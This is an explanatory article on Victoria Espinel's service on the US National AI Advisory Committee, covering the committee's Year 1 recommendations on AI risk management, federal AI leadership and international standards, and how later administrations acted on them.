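# Victoria Espinel on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

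## What is the committee, and what was Espinel's role on it?

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the President of the United States and the White House on artificial intelligence. Congress provided for it in a 2020 law, and the Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members in April 2022. One was Victoria Espinel, president and chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of business software companies. In the committee's first year, she chaired its working group on trustworthy AI. The committee uses "trustworthy" to mean, among other things, valid, safe, secure, transparent, privacy-protecting and fair. The committee's first report, the Year 1 report, is dated May 2023.

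### The 2020 Act and the committee's duties

The law is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization for fiscal year 2021. The National AI Initiative is the federal government's overall program for AI research and policy, and much of the committee's job is to monitor it. The Year 1 report (NAIAC, 2023) reprints, at the back, the thirteen subjects on which Congress wanted advice. Five concern how the Initiative is run: its progress against its goals, whether it needs updating, the balance of its activities and funding, whether its strategic plan is helping to keep the US ahead, and its management. Another five are broader, covering US competitiveness and research investment, the state of the science (including progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AI about as versatile as a person), the workforce, the use of AI in government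 operations such as health care and disaster recovery, and opportunities for different regions of the country.

The remaining three are the closest to Espinel's work. One is whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues. Another is accountability and legal rights: how to oversee AI systems with or without regulation, who is responsible when an AI system breaks an existing law, and how to protect individual rights without stifling innovation. The last is cooperation with allies on research, technical standards and compatible regulations.

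The committee can only give advice. It cannot write rules, direct agencies or spend program money. Its reports go through the Secretary of Commerce to the President and to ten committees of Congress, five in each chamber. Congress asked for the first report within a year of the Act and another at least every three years after that, but the committee still had no members when the first deadline passed.

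The Secretary of Commerce assigned the committee's administration to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The committee went on to promote that framework, and the Year 1 report calls for funding NIST's AI work. These ties are no sign of anything improper, but they are relevant when reading the recommendations.

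### How Commerce chose the members

The U.S. Department of Commerce called for nominations on 8 September 2021 and closed the call on 25 October. It received 487 nominations, about eighteen for every seat it eventually filled. The Act requires at least nine members. The department looked for expertise and a mix of regions and institutions, and it took suggestions from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientific bodies and the defense and law enforcement communities. Candidates went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, disclosed their finances and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. Members had to be US citizens and received no pay. The department set three-year terms, and the secretary could allow a second consecutive term.

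The department announced the names on 14 April 2022, in a release that NIST republished as *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Twelve of the 27 came from companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA, Salesforce, Anthropic and smaller firms such as Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Seven came from universities. Six came from nonprofits, foundations and research institutes, including the chair, Miriam Vogel of EqualAI. Organized labor had one seat, held by Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute. Espinel was the only member from a trade association, and so the only industry member who worked for a whole sector rather than a single company.

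The committee soon lost a member when Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation, who was chairing the working group on international cooperation, resigned in October 2022 to take a job at the Commerce Department. The remaining 26 members produced the Year 1 report.

### Espinel before the committee

In government, Espinel worked on intellectual property and trade. According to her biography in the Year 1 report, she spent a decade working for Republican and Democratic administrations. At the Office of the US Trade Representative, she set up and led an office as the first chief trade negotiator for intellectual property and innovation. She then became President Obama's adviser on intellectual property, the first person to hold that job, and created the White House office that coordinates intellectual property enforcement. Before she joined NAIAC, Obama also appointed her to the main committee that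 advises the government on trade negotiations. She has law degrees from Georgetown and the London School of Economics.

She went from the White House to BSA. In its notice of her appointment, BSA (2022) calls itself "the leading advocate for the global software industry before governments" and describes its members as makers of software that helps other businesses modernize and grow. It is based in Washington and operates in more than 30 countries. Besides lobbying for policies that favor the digital economy, it runs compliance programs that promote legal software use. Her job was to represent software companies to governments, and for three years she also sat on a committee that advised one of those governments. Federal ethics rules applied to her there, as to every member. They required a member who mentioned the committee in a personal public statement to add that the views were not those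 of NAIAC, NIST or the department, which helps in telling her two roles apart.

### Her place in the first year

The committee first met on 4 May 2022. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Vogel used the meeting to announce five working groups, with each member to serve on two. The roster in the Year 1 report lists the members of each group. The sizes below include the working group chairs but leave out Vogel and the vice chair, Google's James Manyika, who belonged to all five groups because of their positions.

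| Working group | Charge | Chair | Size | Espinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy AI | How to lead in developing and using trustworthy AI, and how to assess and govern it | Victoria Espinel | 11 | Chair |
| Leadership in Research and Development | Keeping the US lead in research; long-term investment | Ayanna Howard and Ashley Llorens | 9 | No |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | Preparing and training workers for AI | Trooper Sanders | 9 | No |
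| U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness | The White House AI office, coordination of federal AI work, legal obstacles to leadership | Yll Bajraktari | 9 | Member |
| International Cooperation | Aligning policy and standards with allies; lowering trade barriers | Keith Strier, after Zoë Baird | 10 | No |

Espinel's group was the largest, with eleven members from inside and outside industry. Five were academics, four came from companies, and one, Janet Haven, ran Data & Society, a research institute that studies how data-driven technologies affect people, particularly marginalized groups. Espinel was the eleventh. The group was responsible for two of the thirteen subjects set by statute: ethics and safety, and accountability and legal rights.

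Her second group, on competitiveness, dealt mainly with the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), the White House office set up to coordinate federal work on AI.

Espinel was not on the roster of the international group, so it is hard to credit her with the international part of the Year 1 report. Her absence is a little surprising, since the group's charge included barriers to trade and she was a former trade negotiator. Strier, who then worked on national AI projects at NVIDIA, took over as the group's chair when Baird left.

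### From group draft to committee text

The groups spent their first several months gathering information from federal agencies, outside experts and public comments. They then wrote drafts for the full committee to debate. Their chairs also said which areas they thought the committee should put first, so they had some say over the agenda as well as their groups' drafts.

The committee held three public meetings in its first year. At the second, in October 2022, it heard a panel on the topic Espinel's group covered. Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia, Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins and Michele Gilman of the University of Baltimore discussed what the government was doing well, and what it could do better, to promote fair and unbiased AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had sent comments to the committee, lists a final draft of the report alongside the meeting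 of 25 April 2023.

The committee presents the report as the consensus of its full membership. It also cautions that the report may not reflect the complete opinion of every member or of the organizations they work for.

It is also hard to trace a passage back to a group, because the report has four themes and the committee had five groups. The competitiveness group had no theme of its own, and its subject matter appears mostly under the trustworthy AI theme, which includes the committee's proposals on AI leadership in the White House and the federal agencies. That theme probably drew on both of Espinel's groups, which would have given her two ways to contribute to it. But this is an inference from what the groups were assigned to cover, and it does not show that she wrote any particular line.

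Later documents gave more detail about who did the work. At the end of *FINDINGS & RECOMMENDATIONS* (May 2024), a paper on AI safety, NAIAC thanks six contributors from one working group by name and notes that a quorum of its members reviewed and approved the text. Espinel is in the list of members at the front but is not one of the six.

### Years two and three

The committee reorganized after its first report. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* mentions a plan to realign the working groups. In its second year, the committee began meeting in public nearly every month and issuing short papers as well as annual reports. Espinel's assignments in the months right after the change are unclear, as is her part, if any, in the August 2023 recommendation that global AI gatherings include emerging economies.

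By April 2024 she had moved to NAIAC's International Collaboration group, which she co-chaired with Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI (*Year-Two Insights Report*, 2024). Strier was now an ordinary member of the group, along with David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. A different group, Safety, Trust, and Rights, now handled trust. Haven, Montgomery and the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho led it, and Espinel was not a member. She therefore held her first chairmanship before the reorganization and her second after it, so the second does not apply to the Year 1 report.

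Her new group had a long list of plans for the spring and summer of 2024. It meant to:

- put the committee's law enforcement subcommittee in touch with its counterparts abroad;
- encourage allies to adopt the AI RMF and other standards;
- work with the State Department on recommendations for emerging economies, including ways to narrow the gap between countries in computing power;
- look at how humanitarian organizations such as the Red Cross could use AI responsibly.

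It is unclear how much of this the group finished. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of the committee's published work up to January 2025, has nineteen entries for findings and recommendations. Only the August 2023 paper on emerging economies has a title that refers to an international subject. There is also an October 2024 record of proceedings on AI, civil society and human rights, which may or may not have been the group's work.

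Otherwise, Espinel's name appears mainly in lists. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) include her among the members for the meeting of 22 February 2024, at which the committee heard a panel on AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, but a membership list is weak evidence that she attended. Her association was more visible in September 2023, when BSA's Aaron Cooper spoke at a committee briefing on copyright and generative AI, alongside speakers from the Copyright Alliance and Creative Commons.

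The last major work of her term was a report for the incoming Trump administration. NAIAC's *DRAFT Agenda* (2025) set aside fifty minutes on 28 January 2025 to debate it and vote. In the draft, NAIAC (2025) made proposals in ten areas, from the workforce to law enforcement, and under AI governance it urged the executive branch to help align countries' approaches. Espinel's group covered that subject, but the committee again wrote collectively. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) quotes Vogel and the members who led on literacy and the workforce, and does not mention Espinel. In March, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported that the members had voted on the final version and would send it to the White House through NIST and the Commerce Secretary.

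Espinel's term was due to end the next month. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's web page as of January 2025, lists her term as April 2022 to April 2025, with the same dates for nearly everyone else still serving from the first class. She was eligible for a second term, but it is not public whether she wanted or received one.

### The committee in 2026

The committee still formally exists. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated on 22 July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings. NIST was still inviting nominations and had added to the job description that members might also advise on topics from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. The vote of early 2025 was the last committee action to draw any notice.

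NIST no longer lists the committee's current members and asks anyone interested to send an email. Four people the U.S. Department of Commerce added in September 2024 should still have time left, since their terms run to September 2027. They are Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office; Angie Cooper of the nonprofit Heartland Forward; and Christopher Howard of Arizona State University.

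## What did the report recommend on AI governance and trust?

The Year 1 report groups 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes. The largest theme is trustworthy AI, the subject of the working group Espinel chaired.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Use of the AI RMF; AI leaders in the White House and agencies; civil rights enforcement |
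| Leadership in Research and Development | 3 | 3 | Shared national computing and data for researchers |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | 2 | 6 | A digital service academy; easier immigration for technical workers |
| International Cooperation | 4 | 5 | Wider alliances; joint work on AI and climate |

The trust actions on the AI RMF, smaller organizations and civil rights are closest to the charge of Espinel's own group. Most of the others are about who leads and coordinates federal AI work, which was the job of the competitiveness group. She was an ordinary member of that group. Matching the actions to the groups this way is only an inference, and ideas could easily have moved between the groups because three people (Espinel, Paula Goldman of Salesforce and Daniel Ho of Stanford) belonged to both. Espinel also signed a separate statement at the back of the report,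 and some members dissented, but the actions come from the committee as a whole.

### How the AI RMF works

The first action on trust concerns NIST's framework, which the agency had released four months before the date of the committee's report. Congress had ordered the framework in the same 2020 law that provided for the committee. NIST spent 18 months on it and worked with more than 240 organizations, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on NIST's AI resource site. Organizations of any size and in any field can use the framework.

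The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set the organization's policies on AI risk and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system for those risks and track them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most and act on them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains that governing applies to every stage of an organization's risk management, while mapping, measuring and managing can apply to one system at one point in its life.

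Suppose a federal agency wants to buy software that scores job applications. Under "govern", the agency names an official who is responsible for the tool and can stop its use, and it decides what the vendor must disclose. To "map" the risks, staff write down which jobs the tool will screen for, what data the vendor trained it on and which applicants it might disadvantage. People with disabilities are an obvious group, since the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already warned that hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Staff should also ask whether the agency needs the tool at all.

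To measure the risks, the agency would run the tool on past applications. If the tool advances 50 of every 100 men but only 30 of every 100 women, women pass at 60% of the men's rate. Federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a figure below 80% as a sign of adverse impact, so the agency would need to find out why the rates differ. It would also check whether people with high scores do the job well. To manage what it finds, the agency might demand a fix, add human review and a way to appeal, or drop the purchase. If it goes ahead, it has to keep testing, because both the software and the applicants will change.

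The AI RMF has no pass mark of its own. Two agencies could follow it conscientiously and reach different decisions about the same tool.

### The plan to get the framework used

NAIAC recommended that the White House encourage federal agencies to adopt the AI RMF or a similar framework. The President would start with an executive order directing at least three agencies to try it. Within a year, those agencies would report on the difficulties, the benefits and the case for wider use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), NAIIO or another body would then assess how well the framework had worked across agencies and where to extend it.

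For companies, the committee suggested training, sharing of good practice, procurement rules and conditions on federal funding. NIST could teach small businesses that might struggle with the framework, and OMB could guide agencies on making sure that their contractors had adopted it or an equivalent. Procurement and funding conditions are the strongest of these tools. The framework is voluntary, but a company that needs it to win a federal contract has much less of a choice. (The committee also wanted to spread the framework abroad, under its international theme.)

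There was little evidence for all this. The committee said that civil rights groups, industry, members of Congress and others had received the framework well, and that California was among the places already using it. That doesn't show that the framework reduces harm, which nobody could have known after four months, so the pilot was a sensible way to find out.

It does not appear in the provisions on federal AI use in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, the administration's main directive on AI. Biden went straight to requirements, directing OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety (Federal Register, 2023). OMB was to draw where appropriate on the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding White House principles. These practices included consulting the public, checking data quality, testing for discrimination,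 disclosing AI use, monitoring systems after launch and offering human review of adverse decisions. OMB also had to find a way to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance. This resembles the committee's procurement idea, although the order did not make contractors adopt the AI RMF itself.

OMB issued the guidance in 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. On 23 January, Trump signed another order directing OMB to revise the 2024 memo to fit a policy of American AI dominance, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

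The replacement, M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), it still requires risk management for "high-impact" AI. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists the main changes, including faster adoption, a strong preference for American products and waivers for some high-impact uses.

The framework has changed less than the policies around it. In July 2024 NIST added a profile, which is a guide to a particular use, for generative AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those edits would keep the four functions but could weaken the guidance on fairness, one of the qualities the framework uses to define trustworthy AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework's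 main web page, describes the revision as still under way and announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The framework is also still listed as a topic in NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency updated on 30 September 2026. That title reflects the administration's new name for all AI, which the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

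### Leadership in the White House

The committee thought too few people in the White House were working on AI coordination. NAIIO had had no director since August 2022, and Biden had never filled the post of US chief technology officer. For most of its existence, NAIIO had only three full-time employees, all borrowed from other parts of government. The committee recommended filling both posts immediately and giving NAIIO at least six permanent staff who knew both AI governance and how the executive branch works.

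The report also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government, based in OMB or NAIIO. The officer would put trustworthy AI principles into practice across agencies and decide which agencies needed their own AI chief. Another proposal was an Emerging Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that the Vice President might chair. It would give equal attention to civil rights and equity, the economy, and national security.

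These proposals are hard to score because the committee offered them partly as alternatives. It said that several ways of organizing AI leadership would be adequate, and that the council could either fill in until NAIIO was stronger or work alongside it long term.

Biden chose a council, and his October 2023 order set up a White House AI Council under his deputy chief of staff for policy, with 28 other named officials, including most of the cabinet. It covered only AI, although the committee had wanted a council for emerging technology as a whole. The US Trade Representative, whom the committee had suggested, was not a named member. Biden had another council coordinate agencies' use of AI, with the OMB director as chair and the White House science adviser as vice chair. NAIIO's director was not a named member of either council. The order's sections on federal AI use and implementation did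 not create a Chief Responsible AI Officer or give NAIIO extra staff.

The committee later counted the White House AI Council among its successes, but the idea predated the committee's report. The report cites a 2021 proposal from the National Security Commission on AI, and an amendment and a resolution in Congress that failed. The council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order that established it.

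The fate of the vacancies and the staffing target is harder to trace. Lynne Parker, who was running NAIIO when the committee first met, was back in the White House by April 2025, but as second-in-command of its science office. The White House (2025) quoted her in its announcement of the new OMB memos. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The task force may do some of the coordinating that the committee wanted, but it came more than three years later, under a different President, so crediting the committee with it would be hard to justify.

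### Leaders in the agencies

A 2019 executive order had required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for how they would approach AI regulation. The committee's best evidence was that only four of 40 cabinet-level and independent regulatory agencies had done so: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, and the Environmental Protection Agency.

A 2020 order also required agencies to publish lists of their own AI uses. About 80% of the 220 agencies that the order might cover had not done so, though some may have had no AI to list or a good reason for secrecy. Stronger evidence comes from 23 large agencies that were known to use AI, of which 13 had published no list.

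The figures come from *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Ho, the Stanford professor who belonged to both of Espinel's groups. The committee was therefore relying partly on a member's own research, but this is a small worry because anyone can check the counts against public documents. A bigger limitation is that the figures show only a failure to comply, not whether a senior AI official would have fixed it. On that question, the committee cited research about how organizations adopt responsible AI. It also noted that agencies could hand their AI duties to junior staff, whereas a 2018 law had required each of them to name a chief data officer.

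The report recommended that each agency have a senior official with the staff, money and authority to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate and, if so, to oversee it. An agency could appoint a chief AI officer or give the job to an existing technology chief. The report also called for each agency to write an AI strategy, make clear who was responsible for AI and require vendors to back up their claims. The committee proposed an executive order to require the appointments, followed by an OMB memo to explain the job.

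Biden did almost exactly that. His order gave OMB 150 days to issue its guidance, and each agency then had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer. The largest agencies also had to set up AI governance boards and write strategies. On paper, this is the trust theme's clearest success. In a 2024 summary of its work, NAIAC wrote that the order had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations", and it listed the AI officers first among them.

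The timing and level of detail make some influence plausible, but the committee probably added support for an existing idea rather than causing the change. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services already had positions for chief AI officers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership*, and anyone could have copied the 2018 law on data officers. Biden's order credits a separate task force for the plan to share computing power with researchers, and the AI RMF and the Blueprint for the risk practices, but its passages on AI officers do not mention NAIAC. Nextgov/FCW's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* reported that a NIST spokesman, Rich Press, said in June 2023 that it was up to the President and NAIIO to decide how to apply the advice.

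Trump's OMB kept the chief AI officers in 2025 and planned a council of them within 90 days, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. The emphasis of their job has changed, however. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* describes them as "champions of innovation rather than mere compliance administrators". That July, the AI Action Plan called for making their council the main place for agencies to coordinate on AI, according to the law firm summary *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*.

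The committee also recommended that the government finish what earlier laws and orders had started. OMB was late with its final guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, which was due in March 2022. The government's personnel office had missed a July 2022 deadline to define AI jobs as a separate occupation. The committee asked for money and staff to catch up, and for direct funding for a federal AI advice center that otherwise had to charge the agencies it helped. Biden's order set new deadlines for guidance and hiring, but made everything in it subject to available funds.

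### Money for NIST and help for smaller organizations

NIST was also short of funding. The 2020 Act had authorized more than $1 billion for AI work at several agencies in fiscal 2021, with more in later years, but Congress never appropriated the full amount. The committee named no figure for NIST, but wanted it to have enough for more technical and social science staff, a larger role in setting standards, and testbeds, which are facilities for comparing and evaluating AI systems.

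Biden's order gave NIST more work, including developing tools to help agencies follow the new risk practices, but did not fund it. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST unveiled a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas. The platform fits what the committee asked for, but it is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because testbeds were already part of NIST's job under the 2020 Act and the AI Action Plan had also called for investment in them.

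Small and medium-sized organizations rarely have staff to spare for responsible AI, so the committee recommended that a task force of four agencies set up a body to help them. Government, charities and industry would fund it jointly. It would test methods for building and assessing trustworthy AI, train people to use them and release everything free under open licenses. The committee expected companies to help pay, partly because more trustworthy AI would benefit the whole sector, but it did not want commercial considerations to guide the work.

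The small-business section of Biden's order directed existing Small Business Administration funds toward planning for AI institutes, offered up to $2 million in prize money for business accelerators and called for a review of whether loan programs could cover AI costs. These measures support responsible use as well as commercial growth, but the section does not include the jointly funded organization at the center of the committee's plan.

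### Civil rights enforcement

In the last trust action, the only one in the theme with a specific sum, the committee recommended at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department so that its Civil Rights Division could investigate discrimination by algorithms. The division's budget listed one attorney for this work, and the department had asked for 24 more employees, 15 of them attorneys.

The extra attorneys, at least, were probably not the committee's doing, because Congress seems to have funded them before the report came out. Nextgov/FCW's article on the committee's call for clearer leadership, written when the members presented their text, reported that Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal 2023 and that the division now wanted 25. The 16 positions equal the one existing attorney plus the 15 requested.

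The committee also suggested bringing in technologists on fellowships and temporary assignments, and looking into civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over documents and other information for an investigation. These could help because a rejected applicant, or even a prosecutor, often cannot see what data a company's algorithm uses or how it treats different groups. The Justice Department already had this power in antitrust cases and cases of fraud against the government. The committee recommended only determining whether extending it would help. In his order, Biden told the division to call a meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss how to use their existing powers. The order's civil rights section does not mention new investigative powers.

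## What did the report recommend on international cooperation, and did Espinel shape it?

The Year 1 report contains five actions on international cooperation. Espinel was not in the working group responsible for them, and the evidence that she shaped them is circumstantial. The strongest evidence is that the plan to take the AI RMF abroad extends the main recommendation of the group she chaired. She later led the committee's international work, and was doing so by July 2023.

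### Why the committee wanted shared standards

Governments were starting to write AI rules that did not match. A European Union data protection law in force since 2018 already restricted decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2022 the EU's member states agreed on a common position on the AI Act, a broader law whose duties depend on a system's risk. Canada was working on its own bill. China had restricted AI-generated media such as deepfakes, although NAIAC noted that the restrictions applied to companies and not to the Chinese government.

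The committee wanted the US and its allies to set AI standards, partly for commercial reasons and partly to protect democratic values. It also hoped that working together on AI would improve relations with a wider range of countries. These aims partly conflict. Like-minded democracies can agree on standards fairly easily, but the committee also wanted a shared understanding among as many countries as possible, including some that would not share those values. It didn't explain how to choose between these aims.

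The US already had international work on AI to build on. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles in 2019, and 193 countries had adopted a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The US and the EU also had a joint roadmap for assessing whether AI is trustworthy.

The committee called its thoughts on international cooperation "initial insights" and promised to go deeper in its second and third years. The broadest of the five actions reads like a first attempt. The committee recommended more treaties and agreements to build and share AI systems for public purposes, more meetings of government technology leaders, and support for existing bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. It also said the US should consider an "Accord" or summits on AI, particularly with the Asia Pacific and the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer countries. It did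 not say what an accord would contain.

### Taking the AI RMF abroad

The recommended action on the AI RMF is more concrete. The committee wanted the administration to fund NIST to produce formal translations of the framework, hold workshops at international institutions and give foreign governments technical help, in coordination with the State Department.

Many governments were moving toward rules based on risk, under which software that screens job applicants faces stricter demands than software that recommends films. If regulators describe the risks in the same way, a company can reuse work it did for one country in another. The committee expected shared descriptions of risk to bring regulators closer together, including those in the US and the EU, and to help companies from the US and other democracies comply with future laws.

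Suppose a company sells hiring software in the US, the EU and Singapore. All three ask whether the software treats different groups of applicants fairly and who is responsible if it doesn't, but they use different terms. The company therefore has to interpret each set of questions separately and may run much the same test three times. A table that matches one framework's terms to another's, often called a crosswalk, lets the company test once and file the results under each government's headings.

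That would save work, but it would not make the software legal in Europe. The final AI Act treats most hiring software as high-risk, and the vendor must complete a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. A vendor that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, but following the AI RMF brings no such presumption. The framework also lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, while the Act sets requirements that a company cannot waive. The committee claimed only that wider use of the framework would make compliance easier, which is reasonable, but it never said that a vendor could follow the framework and still break European law.

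The committee's precedent was NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance on managing hacking risks first published in 2014. In a single sentence, the committee argued that NIST's success in taking that framework abroad showed that the AI RMF could become a "common language" too. The two documents are similar in that NIST wrote both and both are voluntary, but countries agree much less on what counts as fair treatment by an algorithm than on what counts as a computer break-in. The EU had also proposed its AI law almost two years before NIST finished the AI RMF, which left less of a gap for a voluntary American framework to fill.

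NIST was already looking for common ground with other countries. In October 2022, the agenda for one of its workshops on the draft AI RMF included a panel on how the framework fit with international standards and national strategies, with speakers from Singapore's digital regulator, the Standards Council of Canada and elsewhere (NIST, 2022). The following April, the agency's director told the committee that NIST was working with allies on international AI standards, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Meeting*. The committee was therefore asking for money and diplomatic help for work that had already begun.

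The work continued after the report came out. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI. A crosswalk with Japan's AI guidelines for business followed in 2024. Both crosswalks put the common vocabulary into practice, although there is no sign that the committee caused them.

President Biden's October 2023 order is a closer match. It directed the Commerce Department to plan how to promote AI standards abroad, guided by the principles of the AI RMF, and the State Department and the US foreign aid agency to work with NIST on a playbook for applying the framework's principles in other countries. However, NAIAC quoted neither instruction in its 2024 account of how the administration had followed its advice. It quoted a more general passage about persuading allies to support voluntary commitments like those American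 companies had made.

The EU has also delayed the deadline that made the committee's case urgent. In 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described the EU's efforts to simplify the AI Act and a call from 44 European chief executives to delay it. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives companies more time to work out how the AI RMF relates to the Act.

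### Climate, diplomats and a research institute

The other three actions would have created or strengthened institutions. The committee said existing climate models work well for the planet as a whole but poorly for local effects, which makes them less useful to individual governments. AI could help through "digital twins", detailed computer simulations of the Earth. Training such large systems uses a lot of electricity and water, so the committee also wanted research on more sustainable computing. It recommended that NOAA (the government's ocean and weather agency) and the State Department set up an international coalition, because laboratories in different countries were mostly working on these problems separately.

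The diplomatic action concerned two State Department offices that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had recently launched, a cyberspace and digital policy bureau in April 2022 and an office for critical and emerging technology in January 2023. The committee wanted both to have more staff and outside experts, technology officers at US missions abroad, and better career rewards for diplomats who work on technology. Congress had already directed the department to give the bureau the amount the administration requested for 2023. The committee thought this was too little but did not say how much would be enough.

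The report called for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), priced at $60 million or more over five years. MAIRI would connect universities and national laboratories in allied countries, with at least one physical center in the US. The National Science Foundation would lead it, and the State Department would handle the diplomacy. The committee suggested nine founding partners (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom), along with collaboration with the EU and some way for emerging economies to take part. The foundation could start without a new law, but the committee wanted Congress to formally authorize and fund the institute.

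The cost works out to $12 million a year, far more than the $1.8 million the US had put into joint AI research grants with Australia, but modest for an institute spanning ten countries. The National Security Commission on AI had already proposed the idea, as had Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where committee member Daniel Ho is a senior fellow.

The committee's evidence that the administration took up these proposals is thin. In its 2024 account, the committee grouped the institute and the State Department offices with the alliances and the AI RMF, and matched them all to the order's section on international leadership. It named no budget, site or founding member for the institute. An executive order could not have supplied the $60 million, because Congress controls spending. For the climate coalition, the committee cited an instruction for the Energy Department to work with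 companies, universities and allies on AI models for science and energy, including work to prepare communities for climate risks. That instruction partly overlaps with the proposal, but it put a different department in charge and did not create a standing coalition.

The State Department's digital bureau was active in AI diplomacy. Atlantic Council's *AI Connect II webinar* describes an event where bureau official Justin Fair discussed AI principles with counterparts from the OECD and Japan.

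### The evidence on Espinel's part

The strongest evidence against crediting Espinel is that she was not in the international group. Her signed statement in the Year 1 report is also evidence against it. Most of the statement is about the AI RMF, but she wrote about its use by the US government and the private sector and did not mention other countries.

Some signs suggest that Espinel had an influence. The trust theme already describes the AI RMF as suitable for any country, and its action on NIST's budget says that a lack of money was limiting the agency's ability to teach foreign companies and friendly governments about the framework. Two members of her trust group, David Danks and Navrina Singh, also belonged to the international group. She served on the competitiveness group with Strier and Yll Bajraktari, who both worked on the international theme. The idea could easily have passed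 from the trust group to the international group, or the other way. Like every other member, she also had a say when the full committee adopted the text.

Minutes might settle the question, particularly those for 25 April 2023, when the committee discussed its draft report, but they are hard to get. CAIDP complained in October 2022 that the committee had not posted its meeting records, and anyone who wants minutes has to request them by email, according to the archive list NIST compiled in January 2025. Even complete minutes might not show who wrote a given passage, because in July 2022 NIST announced a contract for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, to help with the committee's research and draft its reports.

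On 20 July 2023, Espinel singled out the Year 1 report's recommendation to take NIST's framework abroad, speaking in Washington AI Network's *AI Summer Download Featuring Victoria Espinel and Kellee Wicker* (2023), a podcast recorded at a live event. She said she chose it because it was relevant to the international working group "that I chair", but she did not claim to have written it.

Her use of the present tense matters because her official biography, BSA's *Victoria A. Espinel*, describes her as chair of the international group without giving dates. Someone who read only the biography could credit her with the international part of the Year 1 report. But she was still chairing the trust group then, so she most likely inherited the AI RMF action when the committee reorganized. She plainly supported the action by then, and she may have argued for it earlier.

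Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, told the same audience that members had asked to switch groups to work with Espinel. This suggests that Espinel's colleagues listened to her, though it was a compliment made at a friendly event, and Espinel's staff helped teach a program run by Vogel's organization.

### Emerging economies and the summits

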